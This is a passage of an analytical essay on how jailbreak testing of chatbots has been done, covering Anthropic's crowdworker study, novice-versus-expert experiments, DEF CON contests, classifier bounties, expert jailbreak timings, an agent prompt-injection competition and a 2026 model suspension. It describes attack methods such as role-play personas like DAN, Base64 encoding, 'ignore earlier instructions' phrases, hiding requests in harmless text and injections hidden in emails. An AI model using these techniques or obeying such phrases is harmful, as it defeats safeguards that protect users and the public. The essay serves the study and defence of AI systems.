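Measuring each prompt separately and forecasting how well the best one would work might have been more useful for judging how serious the fault was. The measurements would have shown whether the failures were random or came from a few reliable wordings, and the forecast would have suggested how reliable the best prompt might become as more people wrote their own. Because users copy whatever works best, the best prompt's reliability is more informative about a public release than the average.

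## Does it matter who the testers are?

It matters who the testers are. People with jailbreaking experience elicit more from a model than novices do, and paid testers tend to do whatever their pay rewards. Researchers have measured the effects of testers' languages and social backgrounds much less. A public test can attract thousands of varied people but give them so little time that much of that variety is wasted.

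### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In the months before ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of a test by outsiders. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks.

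For each attack, a worker wrote a plan and then talked to an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns. The assistant offered two replies each turn, and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers were instructed to elicit "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and were given some suggested topics, but they chose their own methods.

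The workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were attacking:

- The plain model saw one sample conversation before the worker's first message.
- The prompted model had learned from 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies and offered the two that a reward model scored as least harmful.
- The RLHF model had gone through reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

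Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. By the workers' own ratings, rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack, prompted models were no safer than plain ones, and size made no clear difference. By the reward model's scores, however, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest did as well as rejection sampling models.

That result calls for some caution, because RLHF had trained the models to score highly on the same reward model that then graded them. The workers' ratings did not show the same trend. The replies from rejection sampling were often harmless only because they were evasive.

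About 50 people, a small minority of the workers, made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues separately estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful replies, and found that some were much more effective than others. The main comparison between models still held when they accounted for differences in both the number of attacks each worker made and how effective each worker was.

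Workers counted about 35 per cent of their attacks as successes, but people often disagreed about what a success was. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and gave their own ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

*A* is how often the raters agreed, and *A_c* is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the worker and three reviewers, it was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. If chance agreement were 50 per cent, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 75 per cent of the time. A high success rate may therefore partly reflect a tester's low standards.

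### What the crowdworkers missed

Anthropic's staff also attacked the RLHF model informally and found that some successful types of attack, such as role-play, were missing from the crowdworkers' data. The model produced offensive text when they asked it to act as a malevolent character or to enter a mode named after the internet forum 4chan.

In December 2022, two commenters on LessWrong drew opposite lessons from this. One thought 324 workers could not match "the whole collective mind of the internet". This commenter had looked through the released attacks and found even the most successful ones against the best RLHF model mild and rather boring, while ChatGPT's users had got far worse output from a similar system. The commenter concluded that the workers must have missed a lot, unless Anthropic was much better than OpenAI at building harmless assistants. The commenter also argued that a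 company could learn about role-play within 24 hours, for free, by opening its model to the internet. Nobody knew whether internal testing could do as well, but the commenter counted Anthropic's experience as some evidence that it could not.

The other commenter replied that Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks through informal testing and that these attacks were not hard to find. The commenter concluded that internal testing was good enough to discover this class of attack, and that the bottleneck was building a model that could resist it. The commenter agreed that outside testing was an easy way to find more attacks of the same kind and to learn how effective or incriminating the worst of them were.

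The second commenter was right that insiders could find role-play attacks. Anthropic's staff found them when 324 outsiders apparently had not, which suggests that hiring more workers on the same terms would have been a poor remedy. The staff also knew that training had rewarded the model for being helpful, which a request to play a character exploits.

But role-play is only one class of attack, and it entered the discussion because the staff had found it. An attack that both groups missed would not appear in the paper. Ganguli and colleagues did not say how many employees took part, how long they spent or which attacks only the crowdworkers found, so nobody can use capture-recapture to estimate how many attacks both groups missed. The first commenter's argument is stronger on severity, because an employee who gets one offensive reply learns that role-play can work, but not how far thousands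 of people could push it.

### Skill

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly compared novices with more experienced users. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who answered 5 or less counted as novices, and the other 46 as experts. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants could try as many times as they wanted and stop at any time. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT to help them write prompts.

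Thirty-nine of the novices began by typing the forbidden request unchanged, compared with 11 of the experts, and the model refused every time. Twenty-one novices then tried small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these also failed.

Annotators scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Experts were more likely to reach 2 or 3 and to succeed in several ways, while some novices never got past 0. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise". This is accurate in that many novices succeeded, but experience did make a difference.

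Part of the experts' advantage came from copying. Forty-one of them imitated published jailbreaks, sometimes reusing names such as DAN. (The paper gives this as 95.3 per cent, but 41 out of 46 is 89 per cent.) The researchers also altered parts of one published persona prompt that worked on several companies' models. Changing the character's name made little difference, but removing the repeated statements that the character was immoral, or that it never refused, nearly halved the success rate. Experienced users may learn which parts matter, but a novice who copies the whole prompt gets the same benefit.

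Yu and colleagues also gave 766 failed prompts to a program that used one language model to rewrite each prompt and another to judge the results, for up to 100 rounds. It got 729 to work. The 37 that still failed were short, blunt requests from early in the participants' attempts. By contrast, ChatGPT's help made no statistically significant difference to how well the participants did, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

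The novices' prompts were more varied, which Yu and colleagues suggest was because existing jailbreaks influenced them less. Some novices claimed that the fake story would protect someone from harm or help people recognise false news, and everyone who used this approach got a detailed answer at least once. The researchers called this a new pattern. It was new compared with the 448 prompts they had collected online, but users had already claimed on ChatGPT's release day that they needed bad answers to improve its safeguards.

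If experts and novices think of different attacks, a mixed team can find more than a team of only the better testers. Suppose there are two attacks and the testers work independently. Each expert has a 10 per cent chance of finding the first and no chance of finding the second, and for novices the chances are reversed. Twenty experts have an 88 per cent chance of finding the first attack and never find the second. Ten experts and ten novices have a 65 per cent chance of finding each, so on average they find 1.3 attacks instead of 0.88. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why each additional tester who thinks like the rest of the team helps less than the one before.

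Yu and colleagues' experiment is limited because the participants rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or more. Nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25. A fake news story is also easier to judge than instructions for making a dangerous chemical, where a confident novice might mistake nonsense for success.

### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2023, a much larger and more mixed group attacked chatbots at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an account for the White House science office, called it the first public event of its kind. AI companies supplied eight models, and AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the contest. The participants included 220 community college students (Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*).

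According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. They chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake, reveal a hidden credit card number or explain how to watch someone secretly. When contestants thought they had completed a task, they submitted the conversation for grading.

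The organisers' later transparency report gave success rates for these submissions, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* included some of those rates. The table combines the rates with the conversation counts from the slides.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented geography | 1,069 | 61% |
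| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Claiming some groups are less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages make the tasks look easier than they were, because they leave out conversations that contestants abandoned. Contestants submitted 6,384 conversations, and the graders accepted 2,702. That is 42 per cent of the submissions (the slides give 45.39 per cent), but only 15 per cent of all conversations. Even so, contestants clearly found it easier to get the chatbots to make mistakes than to produce bigotry. Starting from a false premise worked particularly well, since the models often accepted it and elaborated on it.

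The report's executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and requests for a story among the successful strategies, but ITPro Today reported that the chatbots mostly resisted known tricks, including requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. Both could be true if developers had trained their models against famous personas but ordinary requests for a story still worked. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below about 0.5 per cent, by the rule of three.

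The format limits what this exercise can show about users at home. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes, which is less than two and a half minutes per task if they tried all 21. They averaged fewer than eight conversations each, so most could not have tried every task. Walker spent about an hour and a half testing the first DAN prompt, longer than one of these sessions allowed.

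The assigned tasks also shaped what people tried. No task specifically called for instructions for making drugs or weapons, although two let contestants choose which harmful reply to seek. One required them to repeat a known prompt injection, and the other to avoid the techniques on a handout. The second task was closest to what ChatGPT's users had done in December 2022, and it accounted for 678 conversations, about 4 per cent of the total.

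The results do not show how well any one company's model did because, according to the reprinted report, the organisers analysed the text without company labels. Some companies had provided research models with little safety training, while others had added further safeguards. An average success rate across such different systems may not describe any of them.

### Motive

People who jailbreak chatbots for their own reasons may behave differently from those who do it for money or a prize. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. They described the activity as a manual, non-malicious search for the models' limits that depended heavily on teamwork and what they called an "alchemist mindset".

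This fits what DAN's makers told reporters about curiosity and fun. But someone who wanted to commit a crime would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview, so "non-malicious" describes the people the researchers studied better than it describes everyone who attacks a chatbot. Yu and colleagues' experiment also excluded the teamwork emphasized here, because they told participants not to communicate with one another.

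Anthropic's crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insult and changed only the target and the first letter. This produced many attacks with little thought and almost no variety. A user who wants a particular forbidden answer has more reason to keep trying until something works.

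At DEF CON, contestants competed for points and three graphics cards, each worth $4,500. They had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and 191 about overcorrection. The points may explain some of this difference, but the credit card task may also have been easier to understand or more fun.

Testers' wellbeing also affects what they look for. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues warned in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that imagining harmful acts and reading the results can distress testers. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged their workers, most of whom seem to have enjoyed the task, to choose topics they could tolerate. This was a reasonable way to protect them, but it may have left the most upsetting subjects less tested. Child abuse and self-harm were among the less common topics in the attacks that reviewers labelled.

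### Language

It helps to have testers who speak different languages. InstructGPT's training data was almost all in English, and refusals may not carry over to other languages. A team that works only in English cannot check whether they do.

The large tests provide little evidence on whether it matters who the testers are. Anthropic recruited testers only in the United States. At DEF CON, testers could try to get a model to do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English, but only 414 of the 17,469 conversations were for this task.

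Singapore's government has run exercises to broaden red teaming beyond the West. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) on the first explains that red teaming had mostly focused on the West, while harmful content differs between cultures. IMDA, the government agency in charge, reports in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) that participants from nine Asian countries tested models for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. In the 2026 exercise, more than 80 people from 14 countries looked for leaks of private data from AI applications.

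Testers who speak a language can notice an insult or stereotype that a translation would hide. But if the 2026 participants were spread evenly, there were only about six from each country, so one unusually skilled person could change a country's results. The subject also changed from stereotypes in the first exercise to data leaks in the second, so it is hard to say whether adding countries helped.

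### Background

A tester's subject knowledge and social identity probably matter in different ways. Subject knowledge is particularly useful for judging replies. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked about explosives or drugs, but the researchers did not know whether these workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

Who the testers are may also affect which attacks they think to try. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs, although Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code. They thought that a group with more specialists might have tried this. The Royal Society's *Science x AI Red Teaming Workshop Note* describes an October 2023 event that had scientists look for scientific disinformation, partly to learn how useful they would be as testers. But even a panel of experts can have gaps. Gillespie and colleagues observed that the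 outside experts who tested GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

The best evidence on whether testers' social identity matters comes from social media. Gillespie and colleagues recalled that platforms which first relied on their own employees to decide what was harmful often underestimated abuse of women and minorities. The same could happen with chatbots, because testers are less likely to look for a harm that neither they nor anyone they know has experienced.

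Anthropic's data cannot show whether it mattered who the testers were, because the researchers collected the attacks anonymously and could not link them to the workers' survey responses. Of the 115 workers who answered the survey, about half were women, around four-fifths were white, and about two-thirds had at least a college degree, compared with a third of the US population.

A team that resembles the public may not resemble the people who attack chatbots. In the 2025 survey of jailbreaking, far more men than women said they had done it. A developer looking for jailbreaks has reason to recruit people like the attackers, while one worried about offensive replies to ordinary questions should recruit people like its users. OpenAI's feedback contest concentrated on harm in ordinary use, so a team resembling its users would have suited it better.

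Gillespie and colleagues warned that recruiting varied testers can become exploitative when marginalised people are asked to describe their own mistreatment to improve a company's product, especially if they are unpaid. Public exercises can also have purposes that don't depend on finding new jailbreaks. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) includes helping people understand how these systems fail and putting communities' own concerns first.

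### Agreed aims and published results

Even a well-chosen team can produce results that are hard to use if nobody has agreed what it should look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including Anthropic's, the one at DEF CON and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. Some looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowds with little time usually concentrated on whatever was easy to provoke, so they might not have tested for more complex risks.

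Reporting was just as inconsistent. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and only Ganguli and colleagues released all their attacks. Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", in which a company mainly reassures the public. They still thought companies could use red teaming effectively in private. Their sample included only publicly reported exercises, so it may not show how companies usually test.

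As a partial remedy, they proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These cover which version of the model people will test, how much risk is acceptable, who the testers are, how much time they have, who will see the results and who must fix the faults. OpenAI has publicly answered hardly any of these questions about its tests of ChatGPT.

Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, were more concerned with who decides what counts as harm. They pointed out that employees may lack the relevant cultural knowledge and may be unable to refuse the work or discuss it publicly. Outsiders are freer to speak but depend on companies for access and any fixes. Their essay draws on earlier research and does not measure how often these problems occur.

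*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), sets out a common way to record findings that separates the attacker's methods from the weakness they exploit and the harm that results. In one example, a scammer hides a prompt injection in an email that an AI assistant will summarise. The red team identifies the risk, and the product's developers are responsible for fixing it. The shared format makes tests easier to compare within a company, but it does not require the company to publish anything.

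The organisers of DEF CON's 2024 exercise defined its aim by asking for reports of behaviour outside a model's documented purpose and scope. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports. The documentation gave everyone the same standard, but the organisers had deliberately made some of its claims impossible to meet, which guaranteed flaws to find. In *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, CSET welcomed the greater attention to process but still wanted to know how companies tested their own products.

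Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* called for OpenAI to report in more detail on how it acts on red-teaming findings. Ganguli and colleagues had written in 2022 that most organisations have strong reasons not to share findings that could embarrass them.

Stricter aims could also make a test worse at finding surprises. Because DEF CON set fixed tasks, people could compare success rates, but contestants also knew what to look for. Anthropic's looser instructions left room for unexpected attacks, though none of its workers tried malicious code. Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining a list of known harms with open-ended testing. Their reviewers had 20 labels for the attacks they read and often chose "Other".

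## Have larger and more varied tests closed the gap?

Larger and more varied tests have only partly closed the gap. Since 2022, developers have made some chatbots much harder to jailbreak on a few dangerous subjects, mainly biological and chemical weapons. They did this mostly by adding separate layers of defence, and they used larger tests to find weaknesses in those layers. Jailbreaks are often still easy to find on other subjects and in less well-defended models.

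### OpenAI's tests and bounties after ChatGPT

OpenAI prepared GPT-4 more thoroughly than ChatGPT, with six months of testing by outside experts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company chooses these experts. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act independently or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. The paper lists launches for which OpenAI disclosed red-teaming details, from DALL-E 2 in 2022 to GPT-4 and later models, but does not include ChatGPT's.

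Finding a weakness did not always lead to a fix. GPT-4's red teamers found that it could encode and decode text in variants of Base64, and OpenAI then studied whether one model could encode a message for another to read. But GPT-4 answered about a third of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues wrote in Base64. OpenAI either had not trained the model to refuse such requests or had not trained it well enough.

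The version testers receive also affects what they can learn. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model can do but not how the product will behave. Even a nearly finished system may lack the tools that detect and ban abusive users, so only a test after release can cover the whole system.

Ahmad and colleagues admit other limits. A test covers only one version of a product that the developer keeps changing. Testing is expensive, it can distress the testers, and a newly discovered jailbreak may leak. As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. OpenAI reduces the cost by turning testers' prompts into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote more prompts modelled on the red teamers' own, and a classifier checked that the system refused or rewrote them. OpenAI can repeat these tests on every new version,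 though the generated prompts will tend to resemble what people had already found. Ahmad and colleagues also wanted outsiders to set thresholds for acceptable risk, which nobody had done for ChatGPT.

When OpenAI (2023) announced a public bug bounty on 11 April, it did not offer to pay for jailbreaks. SC Media reported that the rules put the content of prompts and replies "strictly out of scope". OpenAI said that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted by TechTarget, and asked people to report them on a separate form. The explanation was accurate, as the history of DAN had shown, but the people best at jailbreaking ChatGPT had no financial reason to tell OpenAI first.

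OpenAI kept this exclusion in the public safety bounty it launched in March 2026. However, it invites reports of jailbreaks involving the harms it considers most dangerous through private bounties, including ones on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic provided the most useful comparison between testers and the public, because it let an invited group attack its defence and later let anyone attack the same kind of defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard the chatbot Claude. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

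To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote example questions and answers for each category. The researchers had these examples translated, reworded and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for users to supply them.

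The output classifier gives a score after every token. In the last part of its training, its prediction at token *T* was the highest score so far:

$$p_T = \max_{\tau \le T} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here *z_τ* is the classifier's raw score after *τ* tokens, and *σ* converts it to a probability. Suppose the probabilities for the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30, and the limit is 0.5. The classifier stops the reply at the third token, even though the fourth is below the limit. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, and checking every token helps with that weakness.

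Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a novice would need correct, detailed answers at many stages of making such a weapon and could not check them. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each stage. The chance of getting one at all *N* stages is 0.6 to the power of *N*, or 0.6 per cent for ten stages and under 0.004 per cent for twenty. Their full model also allows for partial answers, and they did not present it as a precise estimate. In practice the stages may not be independent, and an attacker could find some missing answers elsewhere.

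Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's test required a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest when one answer is enough to do harm.

### The invited bounty and the public demonstration

For the bounty, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They included academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. Anthropic told them how the defence worked and asked them to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

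The demonstration followed in February 2025 and was open to the public. Its results are in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
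| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | Automated grading |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| People who answered every question with one jailbreak | None | One, and one borderline case |

The figures for participants and effort are not exact. Sharma and colleagues estimated the bounty's hours from usage logs, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that their estimate might be too high. Anthropic's count of 339 participants in the demonstration equals the number who passed its first question, so it may leave out people who tried that question and failed.

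The bounty's participants submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six questions, and none contained answers to all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report had answers to more than five. Some questions were much harder than others. When the researchers required only half that detail, over 30 reports had an answer to the easiest question, but only four had one to the hardest.

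Many of the more successful reports took advantage of the grading, either by rewording the questions until they seemed innocent or by getting very long replies that picked up points through volume. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it benefited from an error in Anthropic's setup that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable for judging the classifier, but a real attacker would still have had the answers.

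The system in the bounty was also too strict to release. It refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a system that refuses so much should be hard to jailbreak.

No participant in the demonstration got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal and another borderline, because the participant who wrote the second had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the prompt for some questions. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

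### Why the two results differed

The public did not win by putting in more hours, since the demonstration took fewer than the bounty. Part of the difference could be chance. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the probability of finding none in 4,720 hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28$$

The bounty found no universal jailbreaks, but by the rule of three, that result was still compatible with one about every 1,600 hours of testing. Anthropic could conclude that such jailbreaks were rare, but not that there were none.

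Chance is a less convincing explanation for the four people who answered every question. The demonstration was easier than the bounty in at least one way. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, so they could quickly adjust a prompt that had nearly worked. For most of the bounty, participants had only one retry per report, after learning which of their answers had passed.

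The classifiers used in the demonstration may also have been more lenient than the prototype. By February 2025 Sharma and colleagues had built a second version specifically for chemical weapons, the subject of the demonstration. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic did not state which version it used, but this one seems more likely.

Anthropic argued that the grader and the fixed classifiers both made the demonstration easier for attackers than a real attack would be. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice, and the company could watch for users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those users found. But the contest was harder than a real attack in other ways, because it lasted only a week and people competing for $20,000 had good reason not to share a promising method. DAN's makers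 had no deadline and improved one another's prompts in public.

### The classifiers of 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version of the defence. Further attacks on the earlier classifiers had shown that people could hide a harmful request among harmless text, or get a reply that looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This required more computation, so they added a lighter first check to decide which conversations needed the full check.

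Four systems were tested through bounties, each with eight questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
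| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The earlier design in this table used the same approach as the design in the 2025 bounty but refused very few ordinary requests. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it, which by their own count took an average of 27 hours each. This makes it more likely that the prototype had resisted attacks partly because it refused so many requests.

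The final system first uses a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations to check for signs of harm. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the full classifier, and the whole system needed 3.5 per cent of the computing power of the earlier design. Participants attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak.

That is the best result of the four, but the evidence for it is limited. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. By the rule of three, we can exclude only universal jailbreaks that would turn up more often than about once in 580 hours of testing. The four systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between tests. The improvement in cost and refusals is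 much clearer. Anthropic's prototype refused 44 per cent of traffic, while a later defence refused one request in 2,000.

A bounty's result depends on who takes part. Participants in the bounty on the two-stage system found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. In the researchers' test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of advanced science questions correctly. They then posed the questions using two jailbreaks that had worked against the earlier classifiers, and its score fell to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

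### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses another measure, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, partly by posing as an attacker. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. For questions about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took over seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

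Its experts still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Seven hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but not for a determined group.

Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and other comparisons show uneven progress. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on safeguards at the institute, said that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

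Davies used this to explain why new models often look robust in their system cards, but people on Twitter soon get them to write something toxic. The system card can still be accurate, because the developer may have concentrated on weapons while the users asked for insults. Much of what users got from ChatGPT in its first week, such as instructions for stealing a car, would still fall outside the best-defended subjects.

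### A public competition on AI agents

A larger crowd tested AI agents in a month-long competition that began in March 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Prizes totaled $171,800, and sponsors included the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

About as many people took part in the competition as in the 2023 DEF CON exercise, but they had weeks instead of 50 minutes and averaged roughly 900 attempts each. Over 62,000 attempts, about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour, which included leaking private data, taking unauthorised actions and producing prohibited content.

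Attacks succeeded in 12.7 per cent of sessions overall. The rate was 5.7 per cent when participants typed attacks directly to the agent, as ChatGPT's users did in 2022, and 27.1 per cent when they used prompt injections hidden in outside material. Agents read far more outside material than the first ChatGPT did.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt succeeded for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and most agents failed on nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts. Many attacks that worked on one company's model also worked on another's, so a weakness found in one product may put others at risk.

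Claude models resisted attacks best, but size and general ability made little consistent difference. Using data from the same competition, the UK AI Security Institute calculated that ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). This agrees with Wei and colleagues' argument that making models larger would not be enough to stop jailbreaks.

### Claude Fable 5

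Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of a reported jailbreak. It had released the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards.

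The first public claim came quickly from a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who said he had got around the safeguards and obtained harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak.

The suspension followed a different report. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its first statement, which Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow,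 non-universal jailbreak".

Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. OpenAI's staff had used a similar comparison to justify releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's argument is better supported, because Anthropic named the models it had compared on this task. But the company was defending its own product, and the government had evidently thought the report serious enough to act on.

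Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused harmless requests about programming more often. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, and opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks.

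The company also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to grade jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

DAN would probably have scored high on all of these except the first. A shared scale could help a government decide whether a report justifies withdrawing a product, though the companies drafting this one have an interest in the result.

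### More testers or more layers

Sharma and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the effect of the defences from that of the testers. They tried a random tenth of the prompts from their bounty on Claude with different levels of protection. The success rate was about 16 per cent with no safety training and 14 per cent with Claude's ordinary training. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers to 0.5 per cent. The prompts were the same each time, so the improvement came from the added layers.

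The first two rates are low partly because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were often of little use. In a separate test with computer-generated jailbreaks, Claude blocked 14 per cent of them with its ordinary training alone and over 95 per cent with classifiers added. Ordinary refusals were still weak against deliberate attacks almost two years after ChatGPT's launch.

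The UK AI Security Institute also credits the progress it measured to added layers, such as new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Testers contributed to those efforts by exposing the error that let through 128 tokens, and their attacks on the earlier classifiers led Anthropic to build one that reads both sides of a conversation. More testers make a model safer only if the developer can act on what they find. The agents competition produced 62,000 successful attacks but did not in itself fix any of the 22 models.

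Developers can't extend these layers to every subject without blocking more harmless requests. Few people have a harmless reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon, so a classifier can block such requests without inconveniencing many users. Harmless and harmful requests are much harder to separate in fiction, politics or programming, as Fable 5's extra refusals show.

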